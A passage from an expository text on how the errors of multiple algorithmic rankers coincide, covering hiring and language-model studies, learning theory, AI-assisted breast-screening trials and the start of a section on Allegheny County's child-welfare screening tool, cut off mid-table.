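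A group version of the ratio uses each group's failure rates in place of each person's failures. Suppose the banks' applicants are split evenly between two groups, and each bank wrongly rejects 30% of one group and 10% of the other. The average of 0.3² and 0.1² is 5%, and dividing by the expected 4% gives a group ratio of 1.25. The individual ratio was 3, so most of the overlap is specific to individuals rather than their groups.

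Bommasani and colleagues found a similar contrast in real data. They trained models on United States census records to predict whether a person had a job, had health insurance, or earned more than a set multiple of the poverty threshold. The ratio was close to 1 for racial groups but consistently higher for individuals. An audit that compares only groups would miss most of the effect on individuals.

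The same experiments tested whether shared training data causes shared failures, by comparing models trained on the same sample of people with models each trained on a separate sample from the same population. Across three datasets and four kinds of model, the shared sample generally produced more people whom every model got wrong, although some runs showed no difference or the opposite result. The models' error rates were almost identical in both arrangements, so testing each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference. The difference also shrank as the samples grew, because large samples from one population resemble each other. A vendor that collects its own data from the same hospitals therefore gains little independence.

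A base model is a large model, trained on broad data, that developers adapt to particular tasks. Bommasani and colleagues expected that adapting one base model to several tasks would make failures coincide. But when the tasks were to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch on those photographs shared more failures than models adapted from a common base. They think this is probably because the models trained from scratch all picked up quirks of one small collection, while the base model's much broader training reduced the effect of those quirks.

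How developers adapted the base model also mattered. Failures coincided most when developers left it unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. In the tests on text, a method that left 99.92% of the base model's parameters unchanged produced about as much overlap as one that could change all of them. Counting shared parts is therefore a poor way to predict shared errors, and a regulator who wants to measure overlap has to run the models on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023) did this for systems already in commercial use and found homogeneous outcomes.

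### One vendor and 1,746 jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026, reports the largest test on real decisions. It covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All of the employers used pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each employer, pymetrics trained a machine-learning model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in the pymetrics database. Employers typically rejected applicants the model didn't recommend.

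Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. If every position had independently rejected half of its applicants, more than the actual average of 42%, these figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%. The researchers' baseline uses each position's actual rejection rate, and the share of applicants rejected everywhere exceeded it for every number of applications.

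Some of this overlap arose because forty-two models served more than one company, so anyone who applied to companies sharing a model got the same score from each. But few people did so, and the games are probably a bigger cause. Twelve of them were the same for every position, and pymetrics stored the results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a poor night's sleep carried that result into every application during that time. A random error in one sitting then works like a systematic bias against that person, even if a different model scores each application.

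The researchers contrast this with *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies. There, the share of applicants rejected everywhere was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The contrast is weaker than it looks because Kline and his colleagues deliberately made their fictitious applicants about equally appealing, which left employers little to agree about. Real applicants differ in ability, so sensible employers would often reject the same weak candidates even if they had never shared a vendor. The FAccT study has no independent measure of applicant quality, so it can't distinguish agreement on a correct judgement from agreement on a mistake.

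Its findings on race are less affected by that problem, and they support the opposite conclusion. Over all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, and American regulators start to suspect discrimination when it is below 0.8. But at 10.6% of jobs, the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.8 by a statistically significant margin, and those jobs drew about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. So the racial disparity differed between models, although they came from one vendor and used mostly the same games. It was large at some jobs and absent at others, which the pooled figures hid.

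The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But people can't apply for every job. When the simulation limited applicants to jobs like those they had sought, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected for every job below 0.1%. If the models had erred independently, 10 would have been enough.

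### Rival language models

Models from a single vendor are likely to share errors. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are a harder test because they come from competing companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used public results from two leaderboards where many models had answered the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford's leaderboard had 71 models, and one run by the company Hugging Face had 349. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

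| | Stanford leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

It makes sense to count agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, because two good models will agree on most questions by being right. A model from Google and one from a smaller company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though neither company has announced any connection between the two.

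Models from the same company agreed more, but on the Stanford leaderboard this added only about 2 percentage points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The fitted equation predicts about 74% for two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate. Part of this agreement may be harmless, because some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may tend to give those. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. If the pattern has held as models improved, a buyer who picks the two best products on the market will get two that tend to make the same mistakes.

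The second part of the study is closer to ranking a queue of patients than the multiple-choice questions are. Twenty language models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy, the differences between their scores and the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. With r = 0.65 in the formula for averages, averaging the scores of five such models reduces the typical error by 15%, whereas averaging five independent ones would reduce it by 55%. The true correlation may be lower than 0.65, because any mistake in a human rating counts as an error by every model.

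In a simulated market, 20 firms with the same vacancy each ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been random and independent, 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none, roughly the share expected from five or six independent rankings. As in the pymetrics data, some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job.

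When each firm could hire only one person, the best applicants found jobs least often when all the firms used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory predicts. But the firms did best when they used the latest model from each of five companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety, so a health service should hesitate before buying a weaker ranker just because it is different.

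Correlated errors also limit how well one model can check another. Kim and colleagues used a model to grade other models' answers. It graded weaker models too high, because it accepted any wrong answer it would have given itself, and graded better models too low. A service that audits its ranker with a second ranker should expect the same problem, and needs some cases where it has established the correct answer another way.

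Models can also appear to share an error when the answer used to grade them is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that 37 language models all got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer, and at least some of that agreement arose because the test's answer key was faulty. If several rankers all contradict the recorded outcome for a patient, somebody should check the record before blaming the rankers.

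### A correlation of 0.77 between forecasts

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* compared three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all since superseded, on 568 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting website. Each model estimated the probability of a yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers were probably in the training data. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The paper concludes that the three models are in effect a single forecaster with some noise.

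The figure of 0.77 can't support that conclusion by itself, because both errors contain the same outcome. Suppose two people each pick a probability at random between 0 and 1, without consulting each other or reading the question, and half of the questions resolve as yes. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each random forecast a variance of 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75.

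Two people guessing independently, with no knowledge of the subject, would score almost the same as the three models. The models forecast far better than such guessers would, so the calculation doesn't show that the models were independent. It shows only that, without a suitable baseline, 0.77 isn't evidence for or against their independence.

The paper's simpler and more persuasive finding is that all three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7, 12 and 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points. Across five subject areas, the errors human forecasters made before ChatGPT came out had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' errors, which suggests that the models picked up existing human habits from their training text. Five data points are very few (p = 0.053), but if the suggestion is right, adding a human reviewer to a language model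 adds less independence than it seems to.

### How much agreement is too much

The trouble with the baseline is general. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which has an author in common with the study by Kim and colleagues, went back to the same two leaderboards with slightly larger sets of models. It replaced the assumption of random guessing with a standard model from educational testing, in which

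probability of a correct answer = Φ(a·θ + d).

Here θ is the language model's ability, d measures how easy the question is, a measures how sharply the question separates able models from weak ones, and Φ turns the result into a probability. Agreement counts as excessive only if it goes beyond what ability and easiness predict.

On the Stanford leaderboard, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. The example of the two programs with awkward inputs shows why. Over all inputs, they failed together a hundred times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. But among the awkward inputs alone their failures were independent, so the awkwardness of the inputs explains all of the correlation.

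A second problem, however, is that the estimates of difficulty come from the models being compared. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated, although the models presumably share much of their design and training. This happened because questions that all of them got wrong looked hard. The correlation appeared once the researchers added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right. The same thing happened with 40 closely related models that predicted incomes. Shared errors are therefore hardest to detect in a market where every product is alike.

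A theorem in the paper shows that, for any pattern of joint failures, some set of hidden characteristics makes the models independent once the analyst allows for them. If each question can have its own probability of success for each model, those probabilities can explain every coincidence. An analyst therefore has to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to accept as normal, and should check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

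Some overlap remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When the researchers allowed two kinds of ability instead of one, the models fell into two clusters, which matched their developers and families rather than subjects such as mathematics or reading. The paper leaves the question open for the Stanford leaderboard.

The objection is right about the cause of shared errors, but it matters less to the people affected by them. In the care programme example, every vendor that predicts cost underrates the sick patients in group Y. In an analysis that adjusts for difficulty, those patients would count as hard cases, and the vendors would show no excess agreement. The unadjusted share of people whom every ranker gets wrong doesn't depend on a baseline, so it would still include those patients, provided somebody had measured illness separately. The baseline matters for choosing a remedy. If cases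 are hard because the records lack information, better records might help but a new vendor won't.

### Training models so that their errors don't coincide

Most of this work measures how much the errors of existing models overlap. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer can prevent that overlap. (This is Jon Kleinberg, of the two-employer model.) The developer has one dataset and must produce k predictors that are each accurate but rarely all fail on the same person. When all k are wrong about the same person, the paper calls it a conjunctive error.

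If data were plentiful, the developer could train each of k predictors on its own independent sample, and their errors about a given person would be independent. If each predictor has a probability q of being wrong about that person, the probability that all k are wrong is q^k. With q = 0.2 and five predictors, that is about 0.03%. Cohen and colleagues ask how close a developer can get to this with a single sample.

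Suppose 1% of applicants belong to a qualified but unusual group, and the developer has 100 records. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains nobody from the group, in which case every predictor trained on it may reject the whole group, no matter how many predictors the developer builds. The developer needs 459 records to cut that chance to 1%, and 917 to cut it to 0.01%. Cohen and colleagues' first result is a proof that, in the worst case, no method avoids this need for more data. Reducing a person's conjunctive error to γ may require multiplying the data by a factor that grows in proportion to log(1/γ).

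The main theorem concerns errors that come from chance within the training procedure. Many procedures use random numbers, for instance to set a model's starting point, and a "seed" fixes which numbers they use. Cohen and colleagues require a procedure that is nearly replicable, meaning that if the developer keeps the seed and draws a fresh dataset, the prediction for any given person changes with probability at most ρ. They then train k predictors on one dataset with k different seeds. For a person with q below one half, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − √ρ over the choice of dataset,

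chance that all k predictors are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k.

The proof uses a table with a row for each seed and a column for each possible dataset, where each cell records whether the prediction for one given person is right. Replicability means that most rows have the same entry in nearly every cell, so each seed has a usual answer. A seed whose usual answer is wrong must be wrong on at least half of the datasets. Since the share of wrong cells in the whole table is q, at most a share 2q of seeds can have a wrong usual answer. On all but at most a share √ρ of datasets, no more than a share √ρ of seeds depart from their usual answer. When that holds, a fresh seed is wrong with probability at most 2q + √ρ, and k independently drawn seeds are all wrong with probability at most (2q + √ρ)^k.

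Requiring consistency between datasets produces variety because it rules out the case in which a bad dataset misleads every seed at once.

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.01 and five predictors, the bound on the chance of joint failure is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, compared with a 10% chance of error for one predictor. But this bound holds for only 90% of datasets, and the theorem gives no bound for the rest. A developer who can't tell which kind of dataset they have can therefore be sure only that the chance of joint failure is at most about 10%, no better than with a single predictor. A smaller ρ would help, but the data required grows at least roughly as 1/ρ², so dividing ρ by ten takes at least about a hundred times as much. Cohen and colleagues conclude that unless a developer wants replicability for its own sake, splitting a larger dataset into k parts is the better method in practice.

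The condition on q matters more for the patients in this account. For a reasonably accurate procedure, q is below one half for most people, but probably not for those affected by a systematic bias. If nearly every run gets a patient wrong, more runs won't help.

Conjunctive error, where every model is wrong, is the right measure for someone who applies to five banks and needs only one loan. It is less suited to a national waiting list that merges five rankers by majority vote, because a patient can lose the place when only three rankers are wrong. If each ranker errs independently with probability q = 0.2, all five are wrong 0.03% of the time, but at least three are wrong 5.8% of the time. The theorems cover yes-or-no predictions, and Cohen and colleagues leave ranking to later work.

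They also assume that the answers in the training data are correct. If those answers record what patients cost, a developer could follow the method exactly and produce five predictors that almost never make the same mistake about cost, but all five would still rank the group Y patient with five conditions below the group X patient with four.

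## Double reading in breast screening

European breast screening programmes have two people judge every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) because one may miss what the other sees. By contrast, nobody meant the rival language models in the last section to work together, and researchers measured their overlap only afterwards. The programmes also learn later about many of the cancers that both readers missed. This makes double reading the best-studied use of parallel rankers in medicine.

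Each reader decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. In Norway, readers score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer), and the case goes to a meeting if either reader gives a score of 2 or more. A reader is therefore a human ranker with a cut-off, although nobody limits recalls to a fixed number.

The second reading is independent, or blinded, if the second reader can't see the first reader's decision. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined five services in the United Kingdom's screening programme, and only one of them blinded its second reader. An unblinded reader can look more closely at whatever the first reader flagged, but may also repeat that reader's mistake.

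Programmes also differ in how they settle disagreements, a step called arbitration. Three of the five British services sent a case to arbitration only when the readers disagreed, while the other two sent every case that either reader wanted to recall. In Germany, if either reader finds a case suspicious, both readers discuss it with at least one head radiologist at a consensus conference.

### Either reader, both readers or a third

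Suppose each of two readers finds 80% of cancers and wrongly recalls 5% of healthy women, and their errors are independent. If either reader can recall a woman, together they miss only the 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cancers that both miss. They find the other 96%, but they also recall 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of healthy women. If both must agree to recall a woman, they find 0.8² = 64% of cancers and recall 0.05² = 0.25% of healthy women.

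A third reader who settles disagreements gives a result between these extremes. The first two readers agree to recall 64% of women with cancer and disagree on 32%. If the third reader is as accurate as the others, the programme finds 64% + 0.8 × 32% = 89.6% of cancers. By the same arithmetic, it recalls 0.7% of healthy women, so it does better than a single reader on both measures.

Now suppose the readers tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses a share p of cancers and their misses have correlation r, the chance that both miss the same one is

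p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 12% instead of 4%. In the last two columns of the table, wrong recalls also have a correlation of 0.5, and the third reader is assumed to be as accurate on disputed cases as on others. The assumption about the third reader is generous, because disputed cases are probably harder.

| Rule | Cancers found, independent errors | Healthy women recalled, independent errors | Cancers found, r = 0.5 | Healthy women recalled, r = 0.5 |
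|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reader | 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| Either may recall | 96% | 9.75% | 88% | 7.4% |
| Both must agree | 64% | 0.25% | 72% | 2.6% |
| A third reader settles disagreements | 89.6% | 0.7% | 84.8% | 2.9% |

When readers' errors are correlated, the either-reader rule raises the share of cancers found by 8 percentage points instead of 16. With a third reader, the gain is 4.8 points instead of 9.6, and the programme recalls about four times as many healthy women as it would if errors were independent.

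### The same rules for an order

A screening programme can recall an extra woman without turning another away, but a service with ten places has to choose who gets them, so it needs a rule for merging two rankings.

Suppose a service has ten places, and one ranker puts a case 5th while the other puts it 40th. If the service sorts cases by average rank, this case averages 22.5 and gets a place only if the two lists disagree so much that fewer than ten other cases have a better average. If the service sorts cases by their best rank on either list, the case is certain of a place, because the two top fives together contain at most ten cases.

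Giving one case that place means another case loses it. If the two top fives have no case in common, they fill all ten places, and a case that both rankers put 6th is left out. Adding rankers makes this worse. With five rankers and ten places, only the top two cases on each list are sure to get in.

The median, or middle, rank is the same as the average when there are two rankers, but it can differ when there are three.

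| Case | Three ranks | Average | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belongs near the top, one ranker underrates it | 5, 6, 40 | 17 | 6 | 5 |
| Belongs near the top, two rankers underrate it | 5, 40, 41 | 28.7 | 40 | 5 |
| Belongs near the top, all three underrate it | 40, 41, 42 | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| Belongs near 40th, one ranker overrates it | 5, 40, 41 | 28.7 | 40 | 5 |

The median works like a majority vote, so one bad ranker has no effect on it. With the average, one bad ranker can move a deserving case from 5th or 6th to 17th. Taking the best rank works like letting either reader recall a woman for further tests. It protects an underrated case as long as one ranker places it correctly, but it also admits any case that a single ranker badly overrates.

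Two of the cases in the table have identical ranks, but only one deserves a place. No formula that uses only the ranks can separate them, so the service needs new information and sends disagreements to a third judge to get it. If the two lists share seven of their top ten, those seven cases get places and the judge chooses three of the six that appear on only one list. The judge has only six files to study, but never sees a case that both rankers put 11th or lower.

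### How often two readers err together

In Kelly and colleagues' data, real readers are far from independent. At the service with the blinded second reader, the two readers agreed to recall 2.3% of women and disagreed about another 3.4%, so on average each wanted to recall 4%. If they had chosen independently, they would have agreed to recall only 0.16%. Some of the agreement was correct, since screening found cancer in 0.8% of women. But both readers also recalled about 1.5% of all women even though tests found no cancer, at least nine times as many as expected by chance. Many of these women presumably had harmless lumps that look suspicious to any competent reader.

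Readers also miss many of the same cancers. The study counted every cancer that came to light within 39 months, about 17 for every 1,000 women. First readers flagged 7.5 of the 17. Two readers of that ability would have flagged nearly 12 if their misses were independent, but in the study's simulation, pairs of human readers found only 8.5 to 8.7. Readers could not have avoided much of this overlap, because some of the tumours were too small to see at the time or hadn't yet formed.

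All readers of a mammogram, including AI systems, work from the same image, so a poor image can cause shared errors that a second reader can't make up for. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examined seven features of how a mammogram is taken, such as X-ray exposure and how hard the machine compresses the breast. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that such features affected the performance of both radiologists and AI.

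### What the second reading costs

In the British figures, the second human reader finds about one extra cancer for every 1,000 women. German radiologists using an AI viewer took an average of 50 seconds per mammogram, and at that speed 1,000 second readings take about 14 hours. This may well be worth the time, but breast radiologists are scarce in many countries.

Arbitration takes more time per case than ordinary reading. In Germany about 11% of women go to a consensus conference of at least three radiologists, and fewer than 4% are then recalled. Kelly and colleagues' workload totals imply that they counted one arbitration reading as five ordinary ones.

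Every extra recall of a healthy woman means more tests and some days of worry. Each additional stage can also delay the result. When Kelly and colleagues ran their AI system alongside two London services, the AI reading took 18 minutes, while the median time from screening to the first human reading was two days, before any second reading or arbitration.

### AI in place of the second reader

The simplest way for a screening programme to use AI is as one of the two readers. The model assesses every mammogram without access to the human reader's decision, so it is a fully parallel ranker.

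Kelly and colleagues used records from 115,973 women to simulate replacing one of two human readers with Google's AI system. One human and the AI found 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, 18% to 20% more than two humans. The human-AI pair found 231 cancers that the two humans missed, but missed 40 that they found. Most cancers in each group were of the more dangerous kinds.

Most of the improvement came from the AI's higher sensitivity rather than its independence. The AI alone flagged 9.3 cancers per 1,000, compared with 7.5 for the first human reader, but it also recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%). Adding a human to the AI raised detection by about 0.9 per 1,000, no more than adding a second human to the first did.

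The AI's errors differ usefully from those of human readers because it uses only the current images, while human readers also compare them with the woman's earlier mammograms. On women's first screens, with no earlier images to compare, human first readers recalled 11.8% of women and the AI recalled 7.1%, and the AI found slightly more cancers.

The simulation is limited because no arbitrator saw the AI's opinion. The AI flagged a quarter of the cancers that women discovered between screening rounds, but it marked the exact spot in only 58% of those. An arbitrator who looked at the wrong spot might have overruled the AI.

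Replacing one human reader nearly halved ordinary readings, from 249,916 to 133,943, but increased arbitration readings by 60%. Total reading time fell by 32%. A programme would lose part of this saving if it let arbitrators' workload grow unnoticed.

Two other studies found smaller effects on detection. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025). In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, a simulation on 275,900 mammograms, recalls at one site fell from 9.2% to 7.8% while detection stayed almost the same (7.7 and 7.6 per 1,000).

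AI could also do the arbitrator's job, but the evidence for that is less encouraging. *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* tested a model on 2,257 examinations that had led to a recall. At the chosen cut-off, the model would have prevented 30% of the false alarms, but sensitivity would have fallen from 96.7% to 91.1%, a serious drawback in a programme meant to find cancer.

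### One score that assigns the readers

In the MASAI trial in Sweden, a single AI score determined whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The AI therefore worked more like the national rankings in earlier sections than like a second reader, because it allocated radiologists' scarce attention.

In *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI system Transpara 1.7 scored each examination from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of examinations received each score. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Readers were to recall women in the top 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. They saw the score from the start but turned on the AI's marks only after reading the image themselves. When the software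 failed, as it did for 342 women, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next round.

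| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Human readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. The trial allowed for an increase in interval cancers of up to 20%, and the result was within that limit. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial doesn't establish that interval cancers became rarer.

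The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The AI-supported group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the other 65 would probably have been found at the next round or later, when treatment might have been harder, but some might never have caused harm. Reassuringly, the trial found no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

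MASAI also tested the whole procedure at once. The score, the marks and the instruction about the top 1% could each have contributed to the result, so it doesn't show that one reader is enough for a woman with a low score.

A blind spot in the AI would have different effects in the two arrangements. Suppose the AI always scores one kind of tumour as normal, while each human reader independently finds it 80% of the time. Two human readers, with a third to settle disagreements, would find 89.6% of these tumours. If the AI replaces the second reader, every such tumour that the human reader flags goes to the arbitrator, who confirms 80% of them, so the programme finds 64%. If the AI assigns the readers, each of these tumours gets one human reader, whose decision stands, so the programme finds 80%, or fewer if seeing a low score makes that reader less careful.

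For these tumours, an AI reader with a blind spot is therefore worse than no second reader, because its negative reading counts against recalling the patient. But its disagreements with human readers leave evidence of the blind spot, since someone can count how often arbitrators uphold the human reading over the AI's. When one reader who has seen the AI score decides alone, there is no second reading to compare, and missed tumours come to light only later.

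According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have already begun to adopt the method.

### PRAIM in Germany

Germany's PRAIM study kept both human readers and added an AI system that marked only the examinations it could classify with high confidence. Eisemann and colleagues followed 461,818 women at 12 sites from July 2021 to February 2023. The software, made by Vara, tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist called one of the most suspicious 1.5% normal, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

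After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, while recalls were about the same (37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000). Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of the accepted alerts were for women who had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues think screening would have missed these cancers without the alerts, although the other reader might have caught some of them.

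The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination, and they could already see the "normal" tag in the worklist. Some read the examinations tagged normal in the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together. This left more of the cancers in the comparison group, which could have seriously biased the findings. The researchers corrected for this by giving most weight to situations in which radiologists were about equally likely to use either viewer, and a range of checks gave similar results. A randomised trial like MASAI still provides stronger evidence.

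Cancers still confined to the milk ducts made up about 0.6 of the one extra cancer per 1,000. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could have been due to chance.

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would happen if nobody read the examinations tagged normal. The reading workload would fall by 57% and recalls by 15%, and detection would still be 17% higher than without AI. But the AI would be the only ranker for more than half of all women. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the examinations tagged normal, and these would have gone undetected until they caused symptoms or showed up at a later screen.

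### The British EDITH trial

The EDITH trial should allow a direct comparison of an AI second reader with AI triage, because it tests both in the same programme. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes a plan for 660,000 women at about 30 centres. The trial randomly assigns each clinic day to standard double reading, to AI in place of the second reader, or to triage by an AI score, which sends low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two. In the triage group, a very high score always leads to arbitration.

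An AI arrangement counts as better only if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than two human readers do and recalls at most two more women per 1,000. The trial will compare cancers found and women recalled at the end of its four years. It will compare interval cancers only after the next screening round or after more than three years of follow-up.

Each centre uses one AI product, chosen at random. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reports that there are five products, so a flaw in one would affect roughly a fifth of the centres, and the others would provide a comparison. Near the end of the trial, the researchers will run the products on the same mammograms. The registered aim is to find the most accurate product for each make of X-ray machine. The same data could also show how often the products miss the same cancers, which would matter to any programme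 considering using two together.

The BBC expected the trial to start in April 2025. When the organisers last edited the registry entry, in November 2025, they had not begun recruiting and planned to enrol the first women on 1 May 2026.

### When every score shifts at once

Shifting every score equally did no harm in the six-patient example, but it matters a great deal in screening, where AI usually compares each score with a fixed cut-off.

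Kelly and colleagues installed their AI system at 12 London sites in late 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set its cut-offs using data from around 2016. In the first weeks, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI could still tell breasts with cancer from healthy ones as well as before, so the problem was the cut-off, not the ranking. The researchers raised the cut-off after about two weeks, and the AI's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

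They suspect newer X-ray machines as one cause. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those from its predecessor. When scores shift on only some machines, the ranking of women changes too. If a programme reserved its second readers for the top tenth of scores, women examined on the newer machines would get second readings that would otherwise have gone to women examined on the old ones. MASAI couldn't have shown this problem because all its mammograms came from one model of machine.

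Even a software update to the mammography machine can change how many women an AI system would recall. At a Scottish screening centre, the monthly share of women whom a commercial AI system would have recalled rose from between 8% and 13% before such an update to between 24% and 39% after it. The AI had not changed, and the human first readers' recall rate hardly moved.

A jump like this is easy to notice while human readers are judging the same mammograms, but a fault that made the AI miss one kind of tumour would barely change the recall rate. The London test covered 9,266 women and included only 73 cancers found at screening. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking a single subgroup properly takes 150 to 200 cancers. To find that many, a centre would need to screen more than 10,000 women from that subgroup, and the fault could have harmed many of them by then.

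The maker can also change the model itself. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, compared Transpara 1.7, which MASAI used, with its successor, 2.1, on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The table shows how many cancers each version gave the top score of 10, which would send the examination to a second reader under MASAI's rule.

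| | Found at screening | Interval cancers |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 737 | 200 |
| Top score from version 1.7 | 642 | 90 |
| Top score from version 2.1 | 689 | 89 |
| Gained the top score | 58 | 23 |
| Lost the top score | 11 | 24 |

The update improved the scoring of cancers found at screening. Among the 200 women with interval cancers, the total with the top score hardly changed, but 24 women lost that score and 23 gained it. An evaluation that compared only the totals would miss these changes. A second reading might not have helped most of the 24 who lost the top score, since both of the original radiologists had judged 20 of their mammograms normal.

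The same figures show that a programme would gain little by using the two versions as separate readers. Of the cancers found at screening, version 1.7 gave a lower score to 95 and version 2.1 to 48. If those misses had been independent, both versions would have missed about 6 of the same cancers. They both missed 37, all of which human readers had found. The ratio of observed to expected shared misses, which Bommasani and colleagues use, is therefore about six, and the highest possible ratio here is just under eight.

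## People who can change the ranking: Allegheny County and Spain's VioGén

Public bodies that use risk scores often let an official see the model's score for a case and decide whether to follow it. In breast screening, by contrast, a programme can hide the first reader's decision from the second. Human re-ranking is the power to move a case up or down after the model has placed it. It may protect against a faulty model, but patients on the British liver list don't have this safeguard because no doctor can override their score.

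A reviewer provides a second ranking only if they sometimes disagree with the model for reasons of their own. Someone who sees the score and the facts used to calculate it will probably repeat the model's mistakes. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and the Spanish police both let staff change a model's result, and the evidence from Allegheny is much more encouraging.

### Wrong scores on a child-abuse hotline

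Allegheny County's hotline records roughly 15,000 calls a year about possible child abuse or neglect, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). For each call, a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a score from 1 to 20, produced by the Allegheny Family Screening Tool.

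The tool has two statistical models trained on the county's earlier calls. One predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from the home, and the other whether somebody will call about the child again. Their inputs include child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health records for everyone connected with the call. The worker sees the highest score from either model for any child in the family. If a child scores 18 or more for removal, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", although the worker can still close the case with a supervisor's approval.

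The county investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. The score therefore mostly affects which families get a visit rather than how many.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the database queries supplying the models sometimes wrongly returned zero, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The county made the fault public, which allowed De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, to recompute the scores from corrected records and compare them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. The study covers 11,802 calls on which the worker saw a score and was free to decide.

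| What the screen showed | What the recomputed score showed | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
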